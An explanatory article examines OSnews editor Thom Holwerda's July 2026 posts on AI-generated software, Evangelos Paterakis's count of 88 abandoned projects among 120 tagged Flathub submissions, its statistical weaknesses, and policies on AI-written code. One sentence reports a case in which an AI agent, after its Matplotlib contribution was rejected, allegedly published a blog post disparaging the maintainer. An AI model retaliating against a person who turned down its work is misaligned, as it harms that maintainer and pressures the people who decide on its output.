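# The OSnews report that most AI-generated software projects are abandoned within months

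## What OSnews published in July 2026

OSnews is a technology news site that has covered operating systems since 1997. In July 2026 its managing editor, Thom Holwerda, published two short posts about AI-generated projects, meaning software whose code an AI model mostly wrote at a person's request. *OSNews statement on slopcoded "operating systems"* (2026), published on 1 July, announced that the site would not feature AI-generated operating systems because they "effectively consist of stolen code". *Most slopcode projects are abandoned and deleted within months of release* (2026), published on 7 July, discussed AI-generated software in general. As evidence, it cited a count by the Linux developer Evangelos Paterakis, who had looked up 120 projects submitted to the Linux app store Flathub and found 88 of them abandoned.

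In his two-paragraph statement of 1 July, Holwerda named no project. He wrote that there had been a recent "surge" in AI-generated hobby operating systems (systems written for interest or learning, not for wide use) and told their makers that submitting them was "fruitless". He conceded that one might still slip through, and that other sites could set lower standards if they liked. His 7 July post, which he filed under the site's "Clown car" heading, is an angry commentary on Paterakis's figures and contains no new policy.

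### OSnews and its editor

Holwerda became managing editor in June 2005, at age 20. In May 2026, he put his readership in the hundreds of thousands in *21 years and 20000 posts later* (2026) and looked back on the small operating systems he had followed. One was Haiku, which he said had grown from an unstable promise into something people can use every day. Hobby operating systems rarely get other publicity, so if a site like OSnews refuses to cover one, its makers presumably lose some readers and helpers.

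For much of that time Holwerda earned his living as a self-employed translator. In March 2024 he announced in *Some personal news* (2024) that he was leaving the trade after 14 years to work on OSnews full-time. He wrote that translation was "in the process of collapsing" and linked the words "you know why" to an encyclopedia article on machine translation. He said he had seen the day coming and was not sad about it. At the time, the site earned much less than translating had. He has since removed all advertising, and readers now fund the site.

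He had made his dislike of AI public before July. In the anniversary post he listed it with cryptocurrency, NFTs and the metaverse among the hypes he had "ridiculed and ignored". He also keeps AI out of his own work, from research to images. In February 2026, after the technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up, he explained on OSnews that he wanted any factual errors there to be his own.

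### How an application gets onto Flathub

Paterakis counted repositories, each an online folder that holds a project's code and the history of its changes. A maintainer keeps the project working by fixing faults, answering users and reviewing changes. An outsider who wants to alter the project usually copies the repository, makes the change in the copy and opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the original. The maintainers read it, comment on it, and either merge it or close it.

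Flathub uses this same system to admit new applications. It is the main app store for Flatpak, a package format that runs on most Linux systems and confines each application to a sandbox with limited access to the rest of the computer. In *Flathub Safety*, Blaede describes the store as having thousands of applications and millions of active users. The *Recent changes* page of Flathub Updates, an independent tracker, listed 3,365 applications in mid-October 2026.

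Under Flathub's *Requirements*, a submission must include a manifest, the file that specifies where to fetch the application's code and how to build and package it, but must not include the code itself. The code stays in the developer's own repository, which is unaffected when Flathub closes the pull request. Anyone could therefore check months later what had become of the projects, and Flathub did not remove any repository that had since vanished.

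Flathub's *Submission* sets out the steps. The developer first builds and runs the application at home and checks the manifest with a linter, a program that looks for known errors. The developer then copies Flathub's repository on the code-hosting site GitHub, adds the manifest and opens a pull request. Reviewers reply with questions and requests for changes, and once the developer has dealt with them, a comment on the pull request starts a test build. The reviewers' own checklist, in Flathub's *Review*, has them confirm several things by hand:

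- The submitter controls the web domain that appears in the application's identifier, or, if someone else has packaged the application, the domain belongs to the original project.
- The application works and does what the submitter claims.
- It asks for no more access to the computer than it needs.
- Its name and icon infringe no trademark.

If the reviewer finds no problems, they merge the submission into a new repository under Flathub's GitHub organisation, and the developer receives an invitation to maintain it. The application usually appears in the store an hour or two later. Updates skip this procedure, although people still check certain changes, such as a request for wider permissions.

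Most of the human review therefore happens before listing, and a small group does it. Flathub describes its team as mainly unpaid volunteers and promises developers no deadline for a review. Reviewers may reject applications that do not work properly, do very little, or copy an existing one with minor changes. They also consider a project's age. In a forum thread, *How do you classify and reject applications?*, a submitter learned that applications less than a month old are rejected for lack of development history, and objected that a simple, useful program need not take more than a month to write.

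The concern with age makes more sense given that listing an application commits its developer to maintaining it. In another thread, *What counts as "AI Slop"?*, a reviewer wrote in June 2026 that code that "works for me" is enough on the author's own computer, but strangers who install an application from a store expect to keep using it. Someone has to solve their problems and keep updating the outside code the application depends on. If the developer loses interest, another volunteer has to take over, or the application stays in the store without updates.

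### Vibe coding, coding agents and "slop"

Vibe coding means making software by telling an AI model what you want and reading little or none of the code it writes. The same reviewer thought that many recent submissions were vibe-coded in a few days by "likely inexperienced people who relied heavily on their chatbots". OMG! Ubuntu (2026), a news site for Ubuntu Linux users, looked through Flathub's queue in June and found a "depressing sludge" of vibe-coded projects, most of which it considered spur-of-the-moment variations on existing tools.

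A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little supervision. It can also open the pull request and answer reviewers, so a maintainer may spend an evening explaining a fault to a program. In a notorious case from February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the widely used Python charting tool Matplotlib, rejected an AI agent's contribution because the project was not accepting such submissions. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), the agent then allegedly wrote a blog post disparaging him. Complaints at Flathub are usually more mundane. Reviewers there manually add an "AI Slop" tag to pull requests whose submitters seemed to be replying through a chatbot or had sent in an automated manifest, according to OMG! Ubuntu's July article on Paterakis's count (2026).

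"Slop" is a hostile word for AI output, and people disagree about what it covers. *open slopware*, a list that critics keep of software they consider tainted, defines it as "Anything generated by AI". "Slopcode" refers only to programs; Holwerda uses it freely and does not define it. He also wrote of "so-called" sloperating systems, a pun on "slop". His wording suggests that he did not coin the term, and others have applied it to Microsoft Windows. At Flathub, people can use "slop" to criticize a person's manners as much as the code. In *Publishing my app to flathub*, a developer said he had worked on his application for a month and admitted to mistakes in the submission. He quoted a reviewer telling him not to bother with "a second slop submission".

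Some makers apply the insult "slop" to their own work. SlopLabs, a hobby collective, publishes SlopOS, an operating system that it describes as "built entirely by AI", from the code that starts the machine to the programs a user sees. Its members say that they give direction, review what the AI writes and try again. This is not vibe coding in the strict sense, because somebody reads the code, but SlopOS plainly falls under the 1 July refusal. The distinction matters for any claim about quality, because the same label covers both programs that nobody has read and programs that their makers have checked carefully.

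### The claims in the two posts

Holwerda's prose runs several claims together. They need different evidence, and some could be true while others are false.

In his 7 July headline, Holwerda describes most projects as "abandoned and deleted", but in the body of the post he writes "abandoned or outright deleted", which is more accurate. He gives the rate as 70%, though 88 out of 120 is 73%. In the passage he quotes, Paterakis gives no number for deletions, only "a big portion", and describes other projects as having stopped six months earlier, right after submission. The headline is also broader than the count, which covered only submissions to one store that reviewers had tagged as slop. Holwerda gives no abandonment rate for comparable projects written without AI, so it is unclear whether 73% is unusually high.

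Holwerda blames the code for these failures. He says a middling programmer gets carried away by the tools, then finds "entirely unmaintainable gibberish" that nobody can follow once the excitement fades, and gives up. The quoted figures cannot show whether he is right, because they record whether a project was still going, not why its author stopped. Holwerda gives another possible explanation a few lines earlier, when he writes that nobody cares about these projects, "not even their 'creators'". An author who never much wanted the program would drop it however clean the code was. To show that bad code is the cause, someone would have to examine the code or measure what happens when people try to change it.

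Holwerda also asks a broader question. If the tools are so good, "where is all the amazing new software?" Their promoters had promised that AI would do the menial work and leave programmers free to improve their products, but after years of availability he sees no influx of great applications and no rise in quality. He cites only his own observation, though it carries some weight because he has reported on new software for two decades. The abandonment count does little to support his complaint, because most new projects could fail while a few turned out superb, and AI could also improve established programs that would never pass through a queue of new projects.

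Holwerda's complaint about reviewers is better supported. He describes the arrangement as "Minimal effort for the slopcoders, maximum effort for the reviewers", in which a submitter spends minutes, lets a chatbot do the talking, and uses up volunteers' scarce hours. People at Flathub were saying much the same. The store banned most AI-generated applications in May 2026, but by October it had replaced the ban with a disclosure requirement, according to Linuxiac's *Flathub Reverses AI-Generated App Ban, Now Requires Disclosure* (2026). At the time of the ban, the Flathub developer Bart Piotrowski described a sharp rise in unpleasant exchanges with "entitled submitters" and concluded, in a post that GamingOnLinux (2026) reprinted, "I'm tired." Holwerda had called the ban "mostly good news" on OSnews, while doubting that Flathub would enforce it against well-known developers. The burden on reviewers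 does not depend on the abandonment rate, because they have already spent the time when they reject a submission, whatever its author does next. A high rate means that users would have gained very little from that time even if the reviewers had said yes.

The charge of theft appears only in the 1 July statement, where Holwerda speaks of "Plagiarism, license-washing, and code theft". Open-source code is free to reuse, but on conditions that its authors set in a licence, such as keeping their names on it or publishing any modified version on the same terms. License-washing means passing the code through some process, here an AI model that has learned from it, and treating the output as free of those conditions. Holwerda derives the charge from "the nature of 'AI' tools" and does not say that he compared any AI-generated operating system with an existing one and found copied passages. His claim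 is therefore about how the models work and what their makers owe to the programmers whose code was used to train them. If it is right, it applies to everything such a model writes, including software that is well maintained and widely used.

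## The count of 120 Flathub submissions behind the headline

Evangelos Paterakis, known online as GeopJr, is a software engineer and security researcher from Greece. He writes on his website that he has been building software for nine years and has been a member of the GNOME Foundation, the non-profit behind one of the main Linux desktops, since 2020. He develops the kind of software that Flathub distributes, including Tuba, a program for Mastodon and similar social networks. He published his count in a blog post titled *Democratizing Abandonware* (abandonware is software that its makers no longer support) and subtitled "I'm not digging through this cemetery". As OMG! Ubuntu noted, he acknowledged in the post that his method was not rigorous.

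He judged 32 of the 120 repositories behind the submissions tagged "AI Slop" to be maintained and the other 88 to be abandoned. OpenNET (2026), a Russian open-source news site, reported the same figures. Flathub Updates recorded 62 new applications in the store between 17 September and 15 October 2026, so 120 would be roughly two months of new listings at that pace.

The count is better than a casual impression for two reasons. First, Paterakis counted repositories, so an author who submitted the same program twice appears once. In *How do you classify and reject applications?*, for example, a developer opened a second pull request after a reviewer rejected the first, and the reviewer closed it as a duplicate. The developer then asked Flathub to delete both, and learned that GitHub does not allow anyone to delete a pull request. Second, a submission therefore stays on record even if its author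 deletes the program. A count based on projects that exist today would miss the deleted ones and underestimate how many fail.

### What earned the "AI Slop" tag

The tag was based on chatbot replies and automated manifests, which show how people submitted a program. But OMG! Ubuntu also writes that reviewers rejected the projects because of their heavy AI use, which concerns how people wrote the program. Someone can use AI for one and not the other. A programmer with poor English might write every line by hand and let a chatbot reply to the reviewers, while someone else might generate the whole program and answer each question personally.

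Reviewers seem to have looked at both the code and the pull request. In *How do you classify and reject applications?*, one reviewer said they looked for "signs of AI (mis)use" in either, judging from their experience of reviewing close to a thousand such submissions over two years. The developer said they had put a lot of effort into learning the programming language. The reviewer replied that hard proof was impossible, since a submitter can always deny using AI, and apologised in case the developer had been "caught in the crossfire".

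Another thread, *Some questions about LLMs*, has a more detailed list of signs. The developer of Risuko, a download manager, had asked why reviewers closed the submission as "ai-slop". A reviewer pointed to:

- long, elaborate descriptions of some changes next to bare ones such as "Bump version";
- about 80,000 lines of code added since April, with support for two file-sharing protocols merged on a single day;
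- em dashes in the comments, and comments on internal functions that nobody would normally bother to document;
- no notes marking unfinished work, which programmers usually leave for themselves.

The developer answered most of these points, saying that the 80,000 lines were an initial upload and that code merged in one day wasn't necessarily written in one day. The developer also said that an AI agent had written the comments to satisfy an automatic documentation check, and that earlier versions did contain notes about unfinished work. The reviewer was not persuaded and doubted that anyone on the team would be comfortable publishing the application.

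Risuko has the tag but does not seem to be a throwaway project. Its developer started it to revive Motrix, an older download manager that had gone three years without maintenance, and says they usually resolve reported problems within days. Neither OSnews nor OMG! Ubuntu lists the 120 repositories, so it is unclear whether Risuko is among them. If it is, and its developer is right, it belongs with the 32.

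Several of the signs also have less to do with AI than with haste. Reviewers distrust a project whose code arrives in one huge commit (a commit is a saved change in a repository's history). In *What counts as "AI Slop"?*, a developer who had written an application by hand over two or three months had planned to merge all their commits into one, to hide the debugging and the mistakes, but now feared that a reviewer would call the result slop. A reviewer advised them to leave the history alone. It is sensible for reviewers to look at this, because a history of small corrections is evidence that somebody has been working on the program. But it means that the tag partly selects projects whose developers have shown little commitment so far, and one would expect such projects to be abandoned early even without AI.

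The reviewers' choices probably make the figure too high as an estimate for AI-generated projects in general. A programmer who tidies generated code and answers reviewers in person is less likely to get the tag, and also seems more likely to keep working on the project. The French-speaking developer raspbeguy (2026) describes trying to work this way in *Un code généré par IA est-il obligatoirement du "AI slop" ?*. He built a GNOME application with the coding agent Claude Code, tried to keep its code readable and maintainable by humans, and called the line between a viable program and "AI slop" blurry.

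The sample is also biased in the other direction, because all 120 projects were submitted to an app store, and many people who generate a program presumably never submit it. Among all programs made with AI models, including weekend experiments that stay on one computer, the abandonment rate could well be higher than 73%. The count also excludes software that companies write with AI for their own use and pay someone to maintain.

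### When the tagging began

Holwerda began his post on the count by recalling that Flathub had announced its ban about a month earlier. OMG! Ubuntu took the figures as an answer to the ban's critics, since the projects "swept up in the ban" were apparently not worth maintaining. But the dates show that reviewers were already rejecting such projects before the ban of May 2026, and the count includes some of those earlier rejections.

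The projects that Paterakis described as having stopped six months earlier, right after submission, must have reached Flathub around January 2026. Reviewers already had a rule they could have used then. According to Linuxiac's *Flathub Now Rejects AI-Assisted Apps and Submissions*, the May ban replaced earlier language about low-quality AI-generated submissions. One rejected developer had made their first commit on 25 March and was told that the project was less than a month old, so that rejection came before late April. The developer who asked *What counts as "AI Slop"?* had already seen submissions flagged as slop by 4 June, when a reviewer replied.

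None of this establishes when somebody first applied the tag, and reviewers might have labelled older pull requests later. Still, the 120 submissions very likely come from two periods with different standards. Before the ban, reviewers needed to think a submission was poor to reject it. Afterwards, AI-generated code was normally enough to exclude a project unless it was mature and well maintained, so reviewers could also reject a decent new program. Neither OSnews nor OMG! Ubuntu gives separate abandonment rates for the two periods. If the projects rejected after the ban lasted longer, that would suggest that reviewers had previously been tagging the worst ones.

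### Maintained, abandoned or deleted

Neither OSnews nor OMG! Ubuntu reports what rule Paterakis used to call a project abandoned, such as no commits for a certain number of months. They also do not give the dates of the submissions or explain whether he looked only at commits or also at whether the author was still answering users. OMG! Ubuntu describes the 88 as "no longer under active development" and the 32 as still showing "signs of life". The latter phrase is OMG! Ubuntu's, not Paterakis's, but if he counted any sign of life as maintenance, his standard was lenient.

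The rule matters because small programs can be finished. OMG! Ubuntu complains that AI-generated applications tend to be Pomodoro timers (which divide work into timed sessions), note-taking programs and simple front ends to online services. A working timer does not need new features every month. Andreas Reichel, a developer who commented under Holwerda's post, said that about half of his own repositories look unmaintained "simply because there is nothing to do", while at least two really are abandoned.

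This objection is good but has limits. New programs usually have faults, and an author who cares about a two-month-old application will normally be fixing them. Even a finished program eventually needs updates to the outside code it uses. Nobody deletes a program because it is finished, so the objection applies only to those of the 88 that were still online. To overturn the majority finding, Paterakis would need to have misjudged at least 29 of the 88, or about one in three, which would bring abandoned projects below half of the total.

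The claim about deletion is the weaker part of the headline. For it to be right, at least 61 of the 120 submissions would have to have been deleted, which is more than two thirds of the 88 abandoned ones. Paterakis's phrase "a big portion" could mean 30 of those 88 or 70. Some of the missing repositories may also have moved to another hosting site or become private, though his phrase "nowhere to be found" suggests that he looked for them. OMG! Ubuntu wrote that many had deleted their source code entirely, but gave no number.

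"Within months of release" is roughly right for the projects that stopped right after submission, but neither article reports when the deleted repositories disappeared. "Release" is also a loose term for programs that Flathub rejected, although their developers may have offered them for download elsewhere.

Paterakis looked at all the projects at once, in or shortly before early July, when they were of different ages. An author who submitted in January had about six months in which to give up, but one who submitted in late May had only about six weeks, and hardly any reasonable rule would class a project as abandoned after so short a silence. Recent projects therefore tend to count as maintained whatever happens to them later, so 73% may be too low as an estimate of how many eventually fail. If 20 of the 32 survivors were recent, for example, 88% of the other 100 projects would be abandoned,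 though this is only an illustration because the ages are unknown. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, handles the problem by counting each project only for the time during which someone could have seen it fail. Using it would require the dates when each repository was submitted and last changed.

A short cut-off has the opposite effect, because hobby developers go on holiday, sit exams and change jobs, and some come back after three quiet months. If Paterakis counted all of their projects as abandoned, the figure is too high. The only way to find out how many resumed is to check the same repositories again later.

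### Whether rejection ended some of the projects

According to OMG! Ubuntu, reviewers had rejected all 120 submissions. Holwerda does not mention this and describes them only as applications that people had submitted. The omission matters because a rejection can itself make someone give up. The developer in *How do you classify and reject applications?* ended the exchange by saying that they no longer wanted to publish on Flathub. A rejected program also misses out on the users a listing would have brought, and on the bug reports and thanks that keep many volunteers working.

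Paterakis's observation that some projects stopped right after submission fits this explanation well. It fits equally well with Holwerda's explanation that the developers never cared about their projects and didn't bother with them after submitting. It would also fit if the developers had finished their programs before submitting them.

The Risuko developer reacted differently to being rejected, and hoped to return one day with more users. At least 32 other projects in the count were also still active after their rejection. So rejection does not always end a project, but how often it does is unknown. Tracking AI-generated applications that Flathub accepted could give some idea. OMG! Ubuntu reported in June that the ban spared those already in the store. If most of them had also become inactive, rejection would look like a minor cause. If most had stayed active, the result would be harder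 to interpret, because reviewers had presumably accepted the better ones.

OMG! Ubuntu also concluded from the count that users eager for AI-generated software would not be rushing to other app stores to find it. But the reported figures cover repositories, not users or downloads. Nobody has identified the 32 surviving projects, which could include a popular application or two.

### The missing comparison group

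There is no matching figure for submissions without the tag, which is a serious gap because new hobby projects often fail and Flathub had trouble with upkeep before the argument about AI. In *How do we keep apps maintained on Flathub?*, posted in November, Siosm (2025) wrote that there had been several discussions about how to push developers to keep their applications on current versions of the shared libraries that Flatpak supplies, and that the vast majority of these developers are unpaid.

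OMG! Ubuntu concedes that many open-source hobby projects are abandoned even without AI. It then argues that AI makes abandonment more likely, because it makes projects easier to start and leaves their developers less personally involved. That is plausible, since someone who has spent three months on a program has more reason to stick with it than someone who has spent an afternoon. But the count has no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI-generated projects are abandoned more often than others. Reichel made the same complaint in the comments at OSnews, where he cited research on the survival of open-source projects from before AI coding tools existed.

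The most useful comparison group would be applications that Flathub reviewers rejected during the same months for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a bad manifest or too little development history. Their developers would also have been mostly unpaid and disappointed by rejection. If 70% of those projects had also been abandoned, AI would explain little of the failure rate. If 30% had, Holwerda would have a much stronger case, although some of the difference could still come from the kind of person who submits a program after an afternoon's work.

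### Sampling error and selection

With only 120 projects, some of the result could be luck. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, and the Wilson interval is a good choice for a proportion. To find it, one asks which true rates *p* would make the observed 73.3% unsurprising. A rate counts as compatible with the data if

|0.733 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/120)

The square root is the typical distance between the true rate and the rate in a random sample of 120, and about 95% of such samples fall within 1.96 times that distance. Solving for *p* gives a range from 64.8% to 80.4%. So if the 120 were a random sample of some larger group, one could be fairly confident that well over half of that group was abandoned.

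The 120 submissions are not a random sample. If Paterakis checked every tagged repository, they are the whole set of tagged submissions, and the 73% has no sampling error as a description of that set, though he may have misjudged individual projects. If the larger group is supposed to be AI-generated software in general, the 120 are a sample, but reviewers picked them for looking careless, and the formula for sampling error doesn't account for that.

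An invented example shows how much selective tagging could distort the abandonment rate. Suppose that half of all AI-generated submissions come from careless authors, who abandon 80% of their projects, and half from careful authors, who abandon 40%. The true overall rate is 60%. If reviewers tag 60% of the careless submissions and 20% of the careful ones, three quarters of the tagged projects come from careless authors, and the rate among tagged projects is 70%. Collecting more tagged projects would not correct this error. With 12,000 of them, the confidence interval would narrow to about 69% to 71%, which excludes the true rate of 60%.

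A better count would require choosing projects without regard to how sloppy they look. The disclosure rule that Linuxiac reported in October may have made this easier by accident. Some developers will not be honest about their use of AI, but a researcher could now start from what developers declare when they submit, include the applications that reviewers accept, and check them all after the same number of months.

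## The arguments for excluding, judging or accepting AI-generated projects

People who accept Paterakis's figures can still disagree about what to do with new AI-generated programs. Some would refuse them because they were made with AI. Others would first look at each program and the person behind it. Still others would treat them like any other program, since in their experience plenty of projects fail whatever tools the programmer used.

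### Excluding by origin

Because Holwerda based his refusal of 1 July on the charge of theft, he would reject a well-made operating system as well as a bad one. In an OSnews post, he applied the same reasoning to CertGen, a certificate application. He quoted its developer, Michael Taggart, who was glad to have the program and said it could not have existed without a tool like Claude Code. Taggart was uneasy about this and doubted that anyone could easily separate the technology from its origins or from corporate control. But he also thought that open-source developers could not keep working without support, and that AI was "the help that's showing up". Holwerda answered that the models had learned from stolen data prepared by exploited workers, and he also objected to the data centres. These objections would apply even if CertGen worked perfectly and Taggart maintained it for years.

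Three weeks after his statement, Holwerda (2026) added in *Codeberg’s programmer user base overwhelmingly votes to ban slopcoded projects* that programming is "a form of artistic expression". He reasoned that since writers and painters are against AI, programmers naturally would be too. Members of Codeberg, a code-hosting site, had just voted 358 to 144 to ban AI-generated projects. He also cited polls in which 70–80% of respondents were against AI, and said he was only voicing what most people feel. The vote shows that many programmers agree with him, at least among Codeberg members who vote. Polls about AI in general are much weaker evidence of what programmers think about AI-written code.

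In *The Horrors Persist but So Do I… For now*, Frans Skarman describes feeling outnumbered in his refusal to use language models. He calls it an increasingly "niche stance" that has become exhausting to hold. At a conference this year, he heard a presenter say that probably everyone was using them by now. He recently pushed through a ban on language models in Surfer, a program he has maintained for many years with his former PhD advisor. The two had grown increasingly frustrated with each other, and he expects that somebody will probably fork the project, starting a rival version from the same code.

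A ban can also lead developers to discard work that nobody has faulted. In the comments under Holwerda's OSnews post on Flathub's May ban, the developer of QuickTile, a tool for arranging windows, described closing a couple of unfinished AI-assisted pull requests with an apology. One contained bug fixes and new features, and in the other a contributor had used Claude to write the connecting code for GNOME's desktop. The developer wanted to make Flathub the program's main distribution channel and would not risk exclusion, since a hobby project with irregular hours might not count as "well-maintained" and might therefore not qualify for an exception.

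Holwerda would probably say that excluding AI-generated projects loses nothing of value. In May, Holwerda (2026) wrote in *Twelve ways to be wrong about “AI”-assisted coding* that nobody has ever used AI "to produce anything of value". One counterexample is enough to refute this claim, and the programmer Dan Luu gives a good one in *We should be more ambitious with the software we build*. His acquaintance Michael Malis is building pgrust, a rewrite of the widely used database Postgres. While testing it, Malis found real faults in Postgres itself, including several memory errors and an overflow in the handling of money. Luu points out that Postgres is better for the attempt even if pgrust never succeeds.

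### Cheap to submit, expensive to review

There is also a practical argument for exclusion that does not depend on believing that AI models steal. In *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome*, Sam Saffron (2025) argues that AI tools have made code easy to generate but not easy to review. He works on the forum software Discourse, where he already saw the problem growing. Garbutt (2026) later compared activity across several open-source projects and found that pull requests had increased in every one, nearly tripling in some, while reports of problems were flat or falling in most. He interpreted this as the pattern to expect if agents propose changes directly where a person would once have started a conversation. However, he could not tell how many of the pull requests came from agents, and he calculated his 2026 totals by doubling the figures for the first half of the year.

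As a hypothetical example of the imbalance, suppose an author needs 120 hours to write a small application by hand but only 2 hours to generate one, and a proper review takes 3 hours either way. Volunteers with a combined 30 hours a week can review ten submissions. Keeping them that busy takes 60 authors working 20 hours a week if everyone writes by hand, but only one author working those hours with a coding agent.

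Many of the programs then disappear, so the volunteers' time per lasting application is higher than 3 hours:

reviewer hours per surviving application = hours per review ÷ share of applications that survive

In Paterakis's count, 27% of applications survived. At 3 hours per application, volunteers would spend about 11 hours for each one that survives (3 ÷ 0.27). Its developer has spent 2 hours generating it, plus any time spent on upkeep since. If 60% survived, the volunteers would spend only 5 hours for each surviving application.

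An app store could save much of this time by refusing AI-generated programs without reviewing them. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes to recognise one, turning away 120 takes 30 hours, compared with 360 hours to review them all. The store would lose the 32 that would have lasted, but save about 10 hours of volunteers' time for each. That seems worthwhile if the 32 are more Pomodoro timers, but not if they include a program that thousands of people would use every day.

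The example also shows a weakness in the argument, because the 11 hours depend on the survival rate, not on how the author wrote the code. If handwritten applications also survived at a rate of 27%, reviewers would need 11 hours for each one that survived, and AI would have made matters worse only by lengthening the queue. A longer queue is still a serious problem for a few volunteers, but limiting submissions per person would partly solve it. The 27% figure also comes from projects that Flathub had rejected.

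Reviewers could once treat a finished program as some evidence of its author's commitment, because someone likely to lose interest within a month would rarely spend 120 hours writing it first. A program made with two hours of prompting provides almost no such evidence. Alexander (2026), who maintains open-source software, has noticed the same problem with contributions to existing projects. A person can now ask Claude to list interesting projects, find faults in them and propose fixes, all without using the software. As a result, he writes, "you can easily create the illusion to outsiders that you care". He suspects that many people do this to make their GitHub profiles look better, but allows that some contributors are genuinely interested.

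This argument is strong for an app store, where a volunteer has to answer every submission. It is much weaker for OSnews. Holwerda can ignore an email about a new operating system in a few seconds, and if he writes about one that its author later drops, his readers have lost a few minutes. His refusal of 1 July therefore depends on the charge of theft and his other moral objections, whereas on 7 July he was mostly defending other people's time.

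### Judging the program and the person behind it

LinuxLinks, a site that reviews and recommends free software, chose differently from OSnews. Emms (2026), in *LinuxLinks Policy on AI-Heavy Software Projects*, rejects a blanket ban. The site calls a project "AI-heavy" if generative AI played a substantial part in its code, tests, documentation or artwork, but it sets no percentage because nobody can reliably measure how much of a codebase came from a model. Emms thinks AI can be useful to developers who "understand, verify and take responsibility for" what it produces. His worries include features that do not work as described, needlessly complicated code and unsafe dependencies, all of which can also occur in handwritten programs. AI-heavy projects still rarely appear on LinuxLinks, so for most of their developers the policy probably has much the same effect as a ban, although a careful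 developer's project could be included.

Aaron Brethorst (2025), in *Our Policy on AI-Generated Contributions*, argues that the contributor matters even if the code is acceptable. If his Open Transit Software Foundation wanted AI-generated pull requests, he writes, it could generate them itself. It needs outside contributors who understand the code and can discuss it during review. On this view, someone who pastes a problem into ChatGPT and sends back the answer adds nothing the maintainers lacked, while someone who uses the same model, checks its work and can explain each decision saves them some work.

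Several developers have asked for this kind of examination. In *Asking community and maintainers about posting my tool for everyone to flathub* (2026), the developer of Unisic, a screenshot and screen-recording tool, asked reviewers before submitting anything what standard it would have to meet. The developer said that AI agents write the code, a human reads every change line by line, and both facts are stated in the project's documentation. Unisic was three weeks old and had 341 commits, packages for several Linux systems, ten unit tests (small automatic checks of individual parts) and one accepted translation from an outside contributor. The developer also volunteered that the Spanish and Italian translations were machine-generated, against Flathub's rules, and promised to replace them.

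The developer was clearly open and made more than a minimal effort. But 341 commits in three weeks is about 16 a day, and a reviewer can't quickly confirm that somebody read each one closely. The developer conceded that three weeks "is not a long track record".

raspbeguy had already tried his luck with a graphical front end to Terraform and OpenTofu, tools that set up servers from configuration files. When he submitted it, Flathub's rules excluded programs written mostly by AI "without any meaningful human input, review, justification or moderation". He thought he was on the right side of that line, since he rereads the code and had made the technical and design decisions himself. The reviewers refused the program. He says he could accept a clear rule against all AI, but he resented what he saw as contempt for people who use it, both in reviews and in the project's chat room. He also sympathised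 with the reviewers, who have to wade through one-off projects that nobody will ever look after.

He responded by putting a large notice about AI at the top of the project's description and resolving to find regular users whose feedback would prove that the program was worth maintaining. If it does not catch on, he wrote, the reviewers will have been right to refuse it. This is a fair standard that Holwerda could hardly call lazy, but it is hard to meet when the store does not carry the program.

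Judging each case takes up reviewers' scarce time, so most of the proposed remedies put some of the work back on the author. Saffron would have contributors label a change either as a prototype, which only demonstrates an idea, or as ready for human review, which means it must meet all of the project's guidelines. Abigail Cabunoc Mayes, writing for GitHub, suggests that maintainers deciding whom to mentor look for comprehension, context and continuity. They could require contributors to discuss a problem before sending any code, ask them to disclose AI use, and watch who comes back. GitHub sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in advice that leaves room for them. Still, requiring discussion first would slow the owner of a careless agent more than a careful programmer.

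Other people rely on signs that take longer to fake. The Linux kernel developer Jarkko Sakkinen advises against using open-source software with less than two years of history, because too much newer software is agent output that somebody has dumped online. He now looks for programs through the research papers that refer to them. Luu relies on knowing the author. If he had not known Malis, he would have assumed pgrust was another worthless rewrite, and he does not blame strangers for assuming so, since nobody has time to investigate every such project.

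Reputation and age are quick to check, but using them as criteria disadvantages newcomers. A two-year rule would exclude Unisic until July 2028, however good it became. Judging by acquaintance is even worse for newcomers, and Cabunoc Mayes warns that mentors who rely on instinct tend to pick people who resemble themselves. Holwerda made a similar complaint about the exception for mature projects in Flathub's ban, which he thought insiders would grant to their friends. A ban without exceptions would at least avoid this favouritism, provided that reviewers could detect AI-written code as well in insiders' projects as in other people's.

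Michael Harley, in *Re*, a blog reply to Holwerda's post of 7 July, is closer to this group than to the excluders. He dislikes the word "slop" but thinks Holwerda has raised an important issue, that building software is much more fun than maintaining it. He advises wariness of projects with a single developer, "especially ones a developer coded with LLM coding agents". For Harley, then, AI adds to an existing risk, and he is certain that some projects of this kind succeed. His test would also count against much handwritten software, and it would favour an AI-generated program with three active maintainers over a handwritten one that depends on a single person's health and free time.

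### AI as an ordinary tool, and abandonment as a normal outcome

Andreas Reichel, who wrote both comments under Holwerda's article, objected to the tone in the first. He wrote that small and medium-sized software companies were reorganising how they work around language models, while people who do not even write code condemned anything to do with them. He asked why it was so hard to accept that some people, who had served their customers successfully for decades, found the new tools useful and others did not. He said he did not want to insult Holwerda for avoiding AI and expected the same courtesy in return. Holwerda sees his distance from the trade as an advantage, and said in his Codeberg post that having no boss to please left him free to speak.

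In the second comment, Reichel cited the research on project survival and went through his own repositories, about half of which are still active. He said he did not see how AI-generated code had changed anything, and welcomed Holwerda to "the 1/10 rule of success in real business". Taken literally, that rule means one in ten ventures succeeds. Paterakis's 27% is higher, but it measures how many projects are still maintained, and a maintained project is not necessarily a success.

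Reichel's objection about the missing comparison group stands, but he does not address the burden on reviewers. He can start ten projects and drop nine without taking up a volunteer's time, as long as he keeps them in his own account. The developers Paterakis counted had asked strangers to review their work. Someone could reasonably accept a high failure rate among private experiments and still want an app store to have a strict policy on submissions.

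People who defend AI tools as ordinary can also point out that the tools may help to keep projects going. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) describes a 15-year-old WordPress plugin that he had largely neglected. He made seven commits to it in 2023, and credits a stranger with keeping it alive. He thinks nobody decides to abandon a project; maintenance stops being fun once catching up takes more effort than ignoring the problem. AI agents made catching up easier. He gave them the chores he had been dreading, but he still reads every change and makes the decisions himself. If his experience is typical, the tools that make it easy to start a program on a whim also reduce the devotion needed to maintain one. However, Balter had years of experience with his plugin before he used an agent on it, which someone with a two-day-old program lacks.

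In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in May, James Shore argues that a programmer who writes code twice as fast needs to halve the cost of maintaining each piece of it, or they are trading "a temporary speed boost for permanent indenture". If the cost per piece stays the same, twice as much code doubles the total maintenance cost. If the cost per piece also doubles, the total quadruples.

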